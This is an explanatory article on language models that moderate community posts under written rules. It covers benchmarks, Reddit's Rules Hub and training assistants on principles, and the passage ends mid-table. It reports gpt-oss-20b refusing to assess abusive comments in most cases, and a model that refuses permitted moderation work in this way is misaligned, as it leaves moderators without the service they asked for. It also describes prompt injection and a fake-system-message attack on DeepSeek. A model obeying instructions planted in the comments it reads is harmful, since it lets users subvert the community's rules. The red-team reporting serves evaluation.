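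### Models that read any policy

In newer systems, a developer writes a policy describing what the model should catch and supplies it with each text. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in late 2025, work this way. They return a decision and the reasoning behind it, and anyone can download them. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed.

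OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which the model receives several policies at once and its answer counts only if it is right under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller 43.6% and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time.

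OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, or when a well-explained label matters more than speed. TechInformed reports that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that a reasoning model may be too slow or expensive to check every post.

General models also have built-in standards for what is harmful, so a model trained to avoid swearing may flag it even in a community that allows it. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Contradictory Example Training, which aims to teach a model to interpret policies instead of memorising them. The method uses examples whose correct labels conflict unless the model takes the policy into account.

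The fern comment could supply such a pair because it violates the current Rule 4 but would comply with a version that allows links to free guides. If the training data includes both examples, a model that ignores the rule will get exactly one right. Ordinary moderation records contain few such pairs because moderators judge each comment under one set of rules. A developer has to create them by dropping, swapping or rewriting rules, and then check that the new label is right. For example, a removed insult may still break "No harassment" after "Be civil" is dropped.

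*AI Is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, an article by CoPE's developers in Tech Policy Press, contrasts this training with that of leading models, which tend to classify content in line with their own safety training. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* describes a second version of CoPE that gives a yes-or-no label under any policy. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes it fast and cheap to run.

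### The Jigsaw competition

In 2025 Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, ran a public contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The data combined moderated Reddit comments with hypothetical rules, according to TheJoAI's *Jigsaw*. For each pair, entrants had to predict the probability that the comment broke the rule. Their programs had to finish within 12 hours without internet access, which ruled out sending comments to a large commercial model. Entrants could use freely available models and outside data.

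The competition, which used a custom metric, closed in October 2025. With 39 days left, the entry in 71st place had a score of 0.92 (CLIST, *Jigsaw*, 2025), and the entry in 711th place had a fairly similar score of 0.86.

In their slides, *Jigsaw Agile Community Rules 15th Solution + α*, hasibirok0, Kinosuke and kfsky (2025), whose team finished 15th, report that the teams in first, second and sixth place mainly used small generative language models. Their own entry used two, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They added conventional classifiers and a search for comments with similar meanings, because combining predictions from models that make different mistakes can offset those mistakes. The teams in third and ninth place also used search.

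### Precedents in the prompt

Search can also help a model without further training, by finding decided cases to put in the prompt. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with two "System One Models", Jev and Laya. These models read ordinary text like a language model but return a choice from a fixed list, with probabilities, instead of writing a reply. In the main comparison, the model received either the rules alone or the rules with the five most similar past cases.

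The list of possible answers has to stay the same in both conditions. Suppose the houseplant subreddit has ten rules, and the five precedents cite only Rules 1 and 4. A developer might offer the model just three answers: Rule 1, Rule 4 or no violation. With fewer wrong answers available, accuracy can rise even if the model has learned nothing from the precedents. If the comment broke Rule 7, the right answer is missing, so the model may choose "no violation". On a test in which half the comments are compliant, choosing "no violation" too often lowers accuracy only slightly.

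On PluRule's test set, Jev's exact-rule accuracy was 53.6% when it was given precedents and the full list of rules, and it named the right rule for 43.9% of violations. When the list included only the rules in the precedents, accuracy rose to 58.2%, but Jev named the right rule for only 28.7% of violations. Moderators would probably prefer the first version despite its lower accuracy.

With the full list in both conditions, exact-rule accuracy was as follows.

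| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| HateModerate | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents help some models much more than others. Jev gained 12.35 and 5.20 percentage points on the two PluRule tests and 22.20 on HateModerate, which contains sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. Laya lost 1.4 points on the first PluRule test and gained 1.4 on the second, and on both it scored below the 50% that a program would get by always answering "no violation". Laya improved more on HateModerate but still did poorly, because it flagged almost everything and seldom identified the right part of the policy.

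In the six large communities, Mazzoni and Failla drew precedents from the whole collection, leaving out only the case itself and its paired comment. When they repeated the test with precedents from the training data alone, Jev still gained 11 to 13 points. Their procedure allows precedents that are newer than the case being decided, so a moderator who could use only earlier decisions might see a smaller gain.

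The examples' similarity to the case also matters. When Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two or four randomly chosen examples, its accuracy either fell or rose by less than four points. Even a good search can't help when the right precedent doesn't exist. For PluRule's rules against reposts, the precedents included the correct rule in only 12% of cases, and Jev's accuracy rose by about one point.

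The gains don't show that Jev understood the rules better. On HateModerate, Mazzoni and Failla also gave it precedents without the written policy and replaced the policy labels with arbitrary codes. It scored 52.5%, slightly more than the 50.9% with readable labels. It could match a new sentence to similar old ones without knowing what the codes stood for. On PluRule, adding the written rules to the precedents, with the same short list of answers, changed Jev's accuracy from 72.5% to 71.1% in the large communities and from 58.3% to 58.2% on the test set. The precedents' labels already named the rules, so the full text added less information.

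Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which cases to send to a person. In the large communities, Jev was at least 80% confident in 45% of its decisions, and 79.5% of those were right, compared with 65.1% overall. Laya was that confident in only 2% of its decisions, and half of those were wrong.

### A recipe for 500 decisions

Suppose the moderators of the houseplant community have 500 decisions from the past year: 300 removals, each citing a rule, and 200 approvals. They want a model that flags comments that break a rule and names the rule broken.

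The disputed cases come first. In 30 of them, a moderator restored a comment that AutoModerator had removed, so the label is the moderator's decision. In another 20, two moderators disagreed. These cases go into a separate test and aren't used as precedents, because that would present one side of an open disagreement as settled. This leaves 480 cases. Each must include the rules as they were worded on the day of the decision.

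Next they split the cases by time, using the oldest 340 for training or as precedents, the next 40 for choosing prompts and settings, and the newest 100 for the final test. Comments from the same thread stay together. The random splits in NormVio and ModQ are less suitable here, because if someone posts the same advert ten times, copies could end up in both the training and test sets, and the model would only have to recognise them.

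A split by rule tests whether the model can apply a rule it has never seen enforced. Suppose Rule 6 bans requests to identify a plant outside the weekly thread, and it accounts for 40 of the removals. For a second experiment, the team takes those 40 cases out of the training data and the precedents but leaves Rule 6 in the list. They then test the model on the 40 removals and on 40 compliant comments, so that a model that flags everything doesn't score well. If it finds 35 of the removals with few false alarms, it can apply the rule from the written text. If it finds only 10, the rule may be unclear, or the model may depend on precedents. The team can repeat this with any other rule with enough cases.

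The team should first try a current model that reads the rules without any precedents. They should then add the five cases most similar to the one being decided, chosen from the 340 older cases, and keep every rule available as an answer. With 100 test cases, small differences in accuracy are weak evidence. If the two versions disagree about 20 cases and the one with precedents is right in 14, chance could easily explain its lead, but if it is right in 15 or more, precedents are probably worth including.

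Fine-tuning on this community alone is unlikely to be worthwhile. Zhan and colleagues used 8,000 comments per subreddit, and *CPL-NoViD* did worse than always giving the same answer with up to 450 examples in all. A modern model needs fewer examples, but the team has only 340, spread over several rules. Precedents are also easier to maintain. If the moderators amend Rule 4 to allow links to free guides, they can delete the outdated precedents the same day, but a fine-tuned model would have to be retrained.

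Fine-tuning makes more sense if the team can add thousands of cases from other communities, each with its own rules, or if a large model costs too much to run on every comment. For each removal among the 340 older cases, the developer should then add a copy to the training data with the cited rule deleted from the list and the label changed to "no violation", unless another rule covers the comment. The developer should also shuffle and renumber the rule lists. The team can then run the fine-tuned model on the same 100 recent cases and the same Rule 6 test. If it does better on the recent cases but worse on Rule 6, it has learned more about the moderators' habits and relies less on the rules, and the team should keep the version with precedents.

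## Testing whether the model follows the rule

Researchers can test whether a model applies the rules it receives by changing the rules while keeping the comments the same. Measuring the model's agreement with past moderators can't show this.

### Changing the rule and keeping the comment

The simplest test is to delete a rule and see whether the model's decisions change. The houseplant team collects 100 comments that break only Rule 4, "No self-promotion". It asks two models about each comment twice, first with the full list of rules and then without Rule 4. A model that follows the rules should flag every comment the first time and approve it the second. Model A flags 90 comments and then 85, while Model B flags 80 and then 8. Model A is right both times for at most 15 comments, because it approves only 15 without Rule 4. Model B is right both times for at least 72. A team that looked only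 at agreement with the moderators' past decisions would still choose Model A, because it flags more of the comments under the full list.

Reversing a rule is a harder test. If Rule 4 required members to link to their own work, a helpful reply without a link would become a violation. Some communities have reversed rules. Kachwala and colleagues note that creative showcase communities require the self-promotion that most subreddits treat as spam, and that r/RoastMe encourages insults about people's appearance. A small change, such as allowing links to free guides, tests whether the model applies the rule's full text or only its heading.

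The test also needs edits that shouldn't change the model's decisions, such as rewording Rule 4 as "Don't advertise your own work" or moving it down the list. Without this check, a model that changes its answers after any edit could look responsive to the rules when it is only unstable.

Another option is to keep the text the same and change the definition of harmful. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) uses four public datasets, one of which includes texts with explicit wording but no clear harmful intent. A model should flag such a text if the criterion concerns wording and pass it if the criterion concerns intent.

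Holding back communities and rules from training serves a similar purpose, because the model can't have learned the habits of moderators whose decisions it wasn't trained on. PluRule's data allow this, since 1,128 of its 1,989 communities appear only in the test set and 1,549 of its 2,885 rules have no training case. Unseen rules can closely resemble ones in the training data, so a stricter test would leave a whole type of rule out of training, as *CPL-NoViD* did. PluRule sorts its rules into 27 types, which makes this easy.

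Holding back later decisions for testing prevents a model from answering from memory only if those decisions were made after its training data ends. The moderators in PluRule explained their decisions in public replies before March 2023, so a language model may have read both the thread and the reply naming the broken rule during pretraining.

### PluRule's results

Early tests of prompted models on community rules used simpler questions and weaker models. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes one study that gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the rules of 95 subreddits. For each subreddit, the study used 500 removed comments from an older collection and 500 unremoved ones from Reddit's API. Comments from two sources can differ in date and subject as well as in whether they broke a rule, so a model could do well by picking up on date or subject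 instead of applying the rules.

PluRule closes that gap by taking both comments in a pair from the same discussion. The model must also identify the specific rule broken, if any. It receives the community's description, its full list of rules and the comment, then chooses one rule or "No rules broken" from a shuffled list. Kachwala and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, and three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model with an ordinary version and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering. The test set has 2,834 pairs.

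| Model | Accuracy, comment alone | Accuracy, full context | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 55.0% | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 54.1% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 50.2% | 52.3% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, thinking | 46.1% | 49.5% | 40.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 51.0% | 49.8% | 29.9% | 69.6% |
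| Qwen3-VL 8B, thinking | 40.3% | 44.9% | 32.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 49.6% | 48.4% | 32.6% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, thinking | 37.4% | 45.0% | 29.0% | 60.9% |
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

The last two columns give results with full context. GPT-5.2's best score was 57.7%, with all the context except images. Kachwala and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than a trivial baseline. That is true of the accuracy, but it understates the model's performance, because the baseline never finds a violation and GPT-5.2 named the labelled rule for about 43% of them. In a community like r/santamonica, with seven rules and so eight possible answers, a random guess would be right one time in eight.

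The comparison also depends on how much a missed violation matters. When Kachwala and colleagues counted each violation twice, GPT-5.2's lead over the baseline grew from 7.6 points to 19.3. They present this as a worse result because GPT-5.2's score fell from 57.6% to 52.6%, but the baseline fell further, from 50% to 33.3%.

Accuracy varied widely with the type of rule. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility, 66% on language and 63% on self-promotion, but 47% on rules that require evidence, 44% on relevance and 43% on low effort. A score below 50% means the model would have done better by approving everything. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models do well on rules that most communities share and badly on those that need local knowledge. Their check supports this only weakly. The correlation between how common a type of rule is and how accurately models apply it ranged from 0.11 to 0.40, and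 was statistically significant for just one model. The pattern comes largely from civility and self-promotion, which are very common and fairly easy.

Extra context barely improved GPT-5.2's accuracy. Adding the discussion raised it by 1.2 points, and adding the original post, labels showing who wrote what, and images raised it by another 1.4. These gains are smaller than one might expect, given that most moderators regularly leave the queue to look at context. Either these comments seldom needed context or the model used it poorly. PluRule also leaves out users' histories for privacy reasons, so no model could have recognised a repeat offender.

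GPT-5.2's results look much worse at a realistic violation rate. If 1.84% of comments break a rule, as in Ye and colleagues' stream, 10,000 comments contain 184 violations. The model would name the right rule for about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 2,680 of the other comments, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. That estimate is too low for an ordinary day, because PluRule's compliant comments come from threads where somebody broke a rule, and most comments are easier to recognize as compliant. Even so, moderators would want a model's flags in their queue only if its false-alarm rate were far below 27%.

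These results are from May 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced the model with stronger ones, so they don't show what the best models can do now. Mazzoni and Failla ran PluRule again in October, but only on Jev and Laya, whose scores don't show how well a current frontier model would do. Anyone planning to use a frontier model should rerun the test on it.

### A wrong answer that a moderator might accept

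A single score can hide a lot, as GPT-5.2's answer on the r/santamonica comment shows. The comment told an opponent that they "must work for Dell", the businessman behind the hotel, and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose Rule 2, "Respect other redditors", and scored zero because the label is Rule 6, on paid shills.

A moderator could reasonably have cited Rule 2 as well, since its full text includes a request to disagree gracefully. Lawyers often prefer a specific rule to a general one, which favours Rule 6, but r/santamonica's list contains no instruction for the model to do the same.

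The model's reasoning is harder to defend than its answer. It picked Rule 2 because the crude name "definitely feels like a personal attack", but Rule 2 protects members of the subreddit, not Dell. The model seems to have matched a rude phrase to a rule about rudeness, without mentioning the accusation that broke a rule. If the member had written only "You must work for Dell", the same approach might have found no violation.

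A more informative test would check three things for each violating comment: whether the model detected a violation, whether it cited a rule that informed moderators would accept, and whether its explanation pointed to the right words. GPT-5.2 would pass the first check, arguably pass the second and fail the third. Deleting rules would also help. If Rule 2 were deleted, a model that had interpreted the accusation correctly would switch to Rule 6. If Rule 6 were deleted as well, the model should probably clear the comment, since calling an absent businessman a name breaks none of the remaining five rules.

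### What could explain the low score

Wrong labels can explain only a small part of GPT-5.2's low score. The check described earlier found that PluRule's pipeline named the rule the moderator meant in 96% of cases. If 4% of the labels in each half of the test were wrong, a perfect rule-follower would still score 96% on both the violating and the compliant comments. Correcting every wrong label could raise GPT-5.2's score by at most four points, from 58% to about 62%.

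The 96% doesn't cover the compliant comments, and some of those are probably violations that nobody noticed. If one in ten were violations, a model that followed the rule perfectly would score 93%. GPT-5.2 flagged 27% of the compliant comments. If all of those flags were correct, violations would be several times as common as the 4% to 6% that Park, Seering and Bernstein estimated across popular subreddits. Threads that contain one violation may well contain more, but most of these flags are probably false alarms.

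Overlapping rules, as in r/santamonica, could account for a larger share of the errors. The size of the effect is unknown because Kachwala and colleagues' results don't separate violations that the model missed from those it assigned to another rule. Even if every one of GPT-5.2's errors on violating comments were a defensible choice between overlapping rules, its accuracy would rise only to 86%. The remaining 14 points come from false alarms, which overlapping rules don't explain.

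Disagreement among moderators also limits how high a model can be expected to score. In the r/ChangeMyView study, a second moderator reproduced the recorded decision only about three times in four, even though the only options were to keep or remove. If PluRule's decisions were equally hard to reproduce, a competent moderator might score 74% or less. The true figure is probably higher, because when moderators cite a rule in public, the violation is usually fairly clear. Moderators from a few of these communities could settle the question by taking the test without seeing the old decisions.

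Communities also apply criteria that their written rules don't contain. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members from 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms, and compared the official rules with what the communities did. One subreddit banned self-promotion but let members share their projects on a "Promo Friday". A model that applied the written ban on a Friday would follow the rule but disagree with the community. A group that discussed UFOs set up a separate channel for conflict, where moderators relaxed the rules. Some moderators searched the internet before deciding on a comment.

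This explanation fits the weak scores on low effort and relevance, where the rule's wording leaves most of the judgement to the reader. *VASTU* (2026) tests this kind of local knowledge directly by asking models to tell comments in the top 5% of a subreddit's votes from those below the 70th percentile. It finds that language models struggle to recognise what communities value. But people also upvote jokes and well-timed comments, so a model could fail that test and still apply the rules well.

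PluRule can't show how much of the gap comes from the model itself, because its labels reflect both the rules' meaning and everything else that influenced the moderators. A test that measures the model's share of the gap needs labels based only on the rules.

### The same posts under four sets of rules

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) test whether a model follows the rules by having it judge the same 2,000 posts under four sets of rules they wrote. The sets cover comments on a live news broadcast, chat during an esports match, reviews on a shopping site and discussion on a programming site. Anything a set doesn't forbid is allowed. For example, general insults break the rules for shopping reviews but not those for esports chat.

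GMP covers more than 20 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Performance on changing rules was mediocre. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged an F1 score of 0.61 across the four sets, and DeepSeek-v3.1 averaged 0.60. GPT-4.1's precision fell from 0.72 on shopping reviews to 0.51 on esports chat. Dong and colleagues attribute such drops to safety training, which may lead models to flag offensive words even when a rule permits them.

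That may be right, but the fall in precision is weak evidence for it, because precision also drops when fewer posts break the rules. Judging by how often each kind of abuse appears in GMP's data, between 30% and 57% of posts break the shopping rules, and between 9% and 25% break the esports rules. If the true shares are 40% and 20%, a model with a precision of 0.51 on esports chat and the same error rates in both settings would have a precision of about 0.74 on shopping reviews. That difference of about 0.23 is slightly larger than the one GPT-4.1 showed.

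A better measure would compare the model's decisions on the same post under different sets of rules. For example, among posts that the shopping rules forbid and the esports rules allow, it could measure the share that the model judges correctly under both. GMP's design makes this easy to calculate, but the published scores cover each set of rules separately.

The labels also have a weakness. Three language models, DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, voted on each post, and a human expert decided only when all three disagreed. If all three models tend to overreact to slurs, some labels will contain the same error that the test is meant to detect. The three are also among the models tested, so they are scored against labels they helped produce.

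In GMP's other task, the model must list every violation in each of 1,400 texts. This is closer to real moderation than choosing one violation, since a comment can be a racial slur, a sexist remark and a personal insult at once. Among the texts with violations, 81% had at least two. Models missed rare kinds of violation more often than common ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when each individual label counted equally, but its macro-F1, which gives drug abuse (34 cases) the same weight as insults (575), was 0.54. Missing a second violation may be harmless if the moderator removes the comment anyway, but it matters when the penalties differ or when the rule against the violation the model found is later repealed.

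Two worked examples in the prompt raised the average score on changing rules from 0.58 to 0.61 across six models, and made almost no difference to finding multiple violations. Dong and colleagues recommend turning longer reasoning off, mainly because it lowered DeepSeek's macro-F1 on multiple violations from 0.57 to 0.47 and took seven times as long. The recommendation doesn't hold for changing rules, the task that matters most here, because longer reasoning raised DeepSeek's score from 0.60 to 0.65, though another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 0.57 to 0.55.

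Dong and colleagues excluded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and its larger version from the results because they refused too often. A model that refuses to assess abusive comments can't moderate them, however well it might score on the rest. The 20b model gave no usable answer for about 94% of posts under three of the sets of rules, and for 33% of the same posts under the programming rules.

### Exceptions and missing context

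Rules also interact. If the houseplant moderators added "except on Promo Fridays" to Rule 4, a model would have to recognise the promotion, see that the exception overrides the ban, and notice whether it knows what day the comment was posted. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these steps separately. The researchers took policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, divided them into 93 small conditions, and recorded 92 relations between conditions, such as one overriding another. They assembled 2,166 cases about nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injury, each consisting of an image with text.

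More than half of the cases lack a fact that the policy depends on. For example, a picture of a wound may be acceptable in medical teaching but not on a site for children. At first, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to decide. Lu and colleagues then supply different audiences and purposes for the same picture and ask for a decision each time. A model that ignores the added context will give the same answer every time, so when the correct decision depends on that context, it will get some versions of the case right but never all of them.

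| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which conditions the case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the conditions affect one another | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the context is supplied | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly in every context for the same case | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first four rows are macro-F1 scores multiplied by 100, and the last row is a percentage of cases. The ten models tested include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Two trained experts who had not settled the labels for these cases did the same tasks on part of the data.

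Unlike PluRule, this test includes experts' scores. Experts who read these policies carefully reached the labelled answer in every context for 84% of cases, while the best model did so for 35%. Vague rules and disagreement among moderators can't explain a gap that large. Models were bad at this task, at least in the spring of 2026. The result only partly carries over to text comments and subreddit rules, because the test used images and company policies.

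Safety training didn't help with the structure of the rules. LLaVAGuard, a model built to detect unsafe images, had the highest score for recognising prohibited content, 83.7, but it scored 4.7 on relations between conditions, compared with 25.6 for a general model of the same size. This weakness would be hard to see in a moderation log, because most removals involve plainly prohibited content and few depend on an exception.

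Lu and colleagues also found that giving models explicit rules helped little when the models had to judge whether they knew enough to decide. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 lost 3.8. Every model already had the full text of the policy, and the explicit rules only broke it down into conditions and relations. The models had trouble using the policy even with this breakdown, but that isn't evidence that they ignore rules.

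### Rules Hub and the missing error rates

Reddit's Rules Hub already uses models that read rules. Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators from more than 700 communities tested the tool before Reddit opened it to newly created subreddits in August 2026. Moderators choose whether a suspected violation is queued, filtered or removed automatically, and they can try a rule on older posts before switching it on. Reddit expects a wider release later in 2026 but says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

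Reddit plans to have Rules Hub and two related tools take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators. Hutchinson warns that false positives may increase as people become less involved in individual decisions.

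None of these three reports gives an error rate. The trial was large, with 700 communities, but its size doesn't show how accurate the tool was. In *Reddit mods*, Scott relays a complaint from moderators that Rules Hub could enforce only two of eight rules. One complaint isn't a measurement, but it suggests asking how many rules the tool can enforce as well as how accurately it enforces them.

Moderators could collect some of the evidence themselves. Testing a rule on old comments normally shows how well the tool agrees with the team's past decisions. The team could also test two versions of Rule 4 on the same comments, one that bans all promotion and one that allows free guides. If the tool picks out the same comments both times, it isn't applying the exception. With 50 comments that link to free guides and 50 that link to shops, this would take an afternoon.

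### The case against relying on a prompt

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to writing a policy into a prompt and letting a general model apply it. One of their technical objections is that a moderator's rules are only one layer of a model's instructions. The layers written by the company that made the model take priority, so they can override a rule that looks firm, and the moderator may not be able to see them. Another is that users can write comments that contain instructions to the model, a trick called prompt injection.

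The rest of the argument would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. Moderators learn what their community needs by deciding cases and arguing about them. If a model decides instead, they lose practice and will know less when they next revise the rules. They may also start rewording rules to suit the model, so that the community ends up with the rules its software can apply. Some will keep the prompt secret to stop people evading it, and members will then be judged by instructions they can't read. A model also can't be held accountable for its decisions. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people or supplement their deliberation.

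In GMP, Dong and colleagues attacked DeepSeek with a fake system message, and its score on the changing-rules task fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. Telling it to play a character did more damage on the other task, where its macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.42. Injection is therefore a real danger, but on the changing-rules task the model's ordinary mistakes were the larger problem. Developers can also train models to follow a supplied policy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard and Chakrabarti and colleagues did with CoPE. This should reduce conflicts between a community's rules and a model's built-in standards, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rules.

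If a model misreads Rule 4, the mistake affects every case in the same way, and there is no second reading to check it against. Human moderators offer no guarantee either, since they disagree on 14% to 23% of comments when researchers ask them separately. But when one of six moderators misreads the rule, only about a sixth of the cases suffer, and a colleague may notice.

The worry about lost expertise is plausible but so far untested. Neumann and colleagues argue for it but present no data on communities that have adopted these tools. Rewording a rule until a model applies it correctly might also make the rule clearer to newcomers, who have the same text and no more experience than the model. Many moderators are also exhausted. At a workshop held by Abonizio and colleagues, one moderator from an area prone to natural disasters wanted a model to take over when a hurricane cut off the whole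 team, even if the model was overzealous. Others at the workshop were wary of automation but saw uses in training new moderators and finding the context for a decision, which would still leave people to make the decisions and learn from them.

### When a model's decisions become training data

Once a model removes comments, its decisions enter the moderation log, which may be used to train the next model. The next model can then repeat the first model's mistakes and make them more often. Suppose the houseplant subreddit gets 100 harmless thank-yous, which no rule forbids, and the first model mistakenly removes 70. Moderators restore a fifth of those, which leaves 56 of the 100 marked as violations. A second model trained on this log learns that a thank-you is 56% likely to be a violation. If it removes every comment it rates as more than 50% likely to break a rule, it removes all 100. Moderators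 again restore a fifth, and the new log marks 80 as violations.

A test drawn from that log would give a higher score for making the mistake. The second model would score 80% on thank-yous, while a model that followed the rules and kept every thank-you would score 20%.

Moderators can stop the cycle by reversing enough errors. In this example, the second model would have approved thank-yous if the moderators had restored more than 20 of the first 70, since fewer than half would then have been mislabeled. But people who review a machine's decisions tend to defer to them. The Next Web cites research from Wharton in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. If moderators accepted wrong removals at that rate, they would restore only a fifth of them, even after checking every one.

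Bots have made most removals on Reddit for years, but researchers could usually spot them because AutoModerator has a recognisable name and keyword filters make crude mistakes. Newer tools are harder to distinguish from people. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Reddit added AI-suggested removal reasons in March. When a moderator accepts one, it may appear under the moderator's name, where PluRule's search for account names containing "bot" would miss it.

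PluRule's matching method might favour machine-suggested reasons, because one that restates the rule would match it easily and a moderator's own "come on, you know better" would not. A corpus built this way from 2026 data could therefore contain a larger share of machine-suggested reasons than Reddit does.

Moderators may also reword the rules to suit the model, as Neumann and colleagues expect. Both the rules and the labels would then move towards what the model already does, and agreement would rise from year to year even if the model got no better at following an unfamiliar rule. Detecting this would require a rule-change test or judgements from people who haven't seen the model's answer.

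Each log entry should therefore record who or what made the decision, which versions of the rules and the model were in use, and whether a person accepted the model's suggestion or decided before seeing it. Builders can then leave unreviewed machine decisions out of the training data. Decisions made before the tools were introduced are a useful fixed test, but they go out of date as the rules change. The houseplant moderators could update their test each month by judging 50 comments, drawn at random from both those the model removed and those it kept, without seeing its decisions.

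## From judging posts to governing an assistant's own behaviour

A moderator decides whether other people's posts may stay up, while an assistant has to apply rules to its own answer as it writes and still make the answer useful. Training a model to moderate might make it better at following rules itself, but no published study appears to have tested this directly by training a model on community rules and enforcement decisions and then checking its own answers. Related experiments provide mixed evidence.

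### One rule, a removed comment and a draft

*MoMoE* lists "No medical advice" among the rules of r/science. Suppose a member comments on a trial of magnesium for migraines, "Forget your prescription and take 600 mg every night," and a moderator removes the comment under that rule.

Suppose a science website gives its assistant the same rule. A user asks what dose the trial used and whether to try it. The assistant drafts, "Participants took 600 mg a day and had fewer migraines. You could start with half that and see how you feel." The first sentence reports a result, and the second gives medical advice. A moderator could remove the whole text, but an assistant that did so would leave a reasonable question unanswered. The assistant should keep the first sentence and replace the second with a suggestion to ask a doctor. The label "removed" indicates that something is wrong with a text, but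 not which part to change or what to write instead.

Some rules also change meaning when an assistant has to follow them. The houseplant subreddit's Rule 4, for example, bans self-promotion. If the company that runs the assistant sells fertiliser, moderators' decisions about members' blogs don't settle whether the assistant breaks the rule by recommending that fertiliser.

### Using the cases as a judge, as lessons or as a test

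A developer could train a rule-conditioned model on moderation cases and use it to judge an assistant's drafts. The assistant writes several drafts for each request, the judge scores them for compliance, and another grader scores them for helpfulness. Training then favours the drafts with the best combined scores.

The judge was trained on blunt comments, but the assistant's drafts are polite. A draft that says "You could start with half that" may pass because it doesn't resemble anything moderators removed. Suppose 5% of drafts contain advice that the judge fails to flag, and the helpfulness grader gives advice higher scores. The chance of at least one such draft among 16 is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, and it may well get the top score. The developer therefore needs to check the judge against human labels on a few hundred of the assistant's drafts, and to repeat the check as training changes how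 the assistant writes.

Cases can also teach a model to reason from a written rule to a decision if each case includes an explanation. For the magnesium comment, the explanation would say that the rule covers advice about treatment, that the comment tells readers to stop a prescription and take a dose, and that no exception applies. Someone who knows the community should check each explanation, because a model can invent a plausible reason for almost any decision. The developer trains the assistant on the explanations together with the decisions, then adds examples in which the assistant checks and revises its own drafts in the same way.

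The third use tests the assistant without training it. The tester turns a removed comment into a request for something similar. For example, r/AskHistorians doesn't allow comments that consist solely of jokes. The tester asks for a one-line joke about Napoleon, once under those rules and once under the rules of a humour community. The assistant passes if it declines or offers some history the first time and tells the joke the second time. An assistant that refuses both times fails. This use depends least on moderators' habits, because the tester can drop doubtful cases and have people judge the new answers against the text of the rules.

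### How laboratories train on written principles

AI companies already train assistants on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model does most of the judging. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. A copy criticises each answer under a randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model produces pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the chosen ones more likely.

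Rule-based rewards use more specific rules to rank answers from acceptable to unacceptable, and the ranking becomes the training score. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about the specification before it answers.

A newer method, described in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model is trained on documents that discuss a specification and the reasons for it. In one experiment, two copies of a small model were trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the second's by attachment to America. Both copies were then trained on the same statements of these preferences. The first went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more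 pro-American political opinions.

Enforcement decisions are ambiguous in the same way. Removing the magnesium comment fits a rule against medical advice, a rule against anecdotes, or a dislike of bossy people. If the developer doesn't give the reason, the model may learn any of these.

| Method | Where moderation cases could enter | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | As precedents when a model criticises an answer or chooses between two | Better answers to replace the bad ones |
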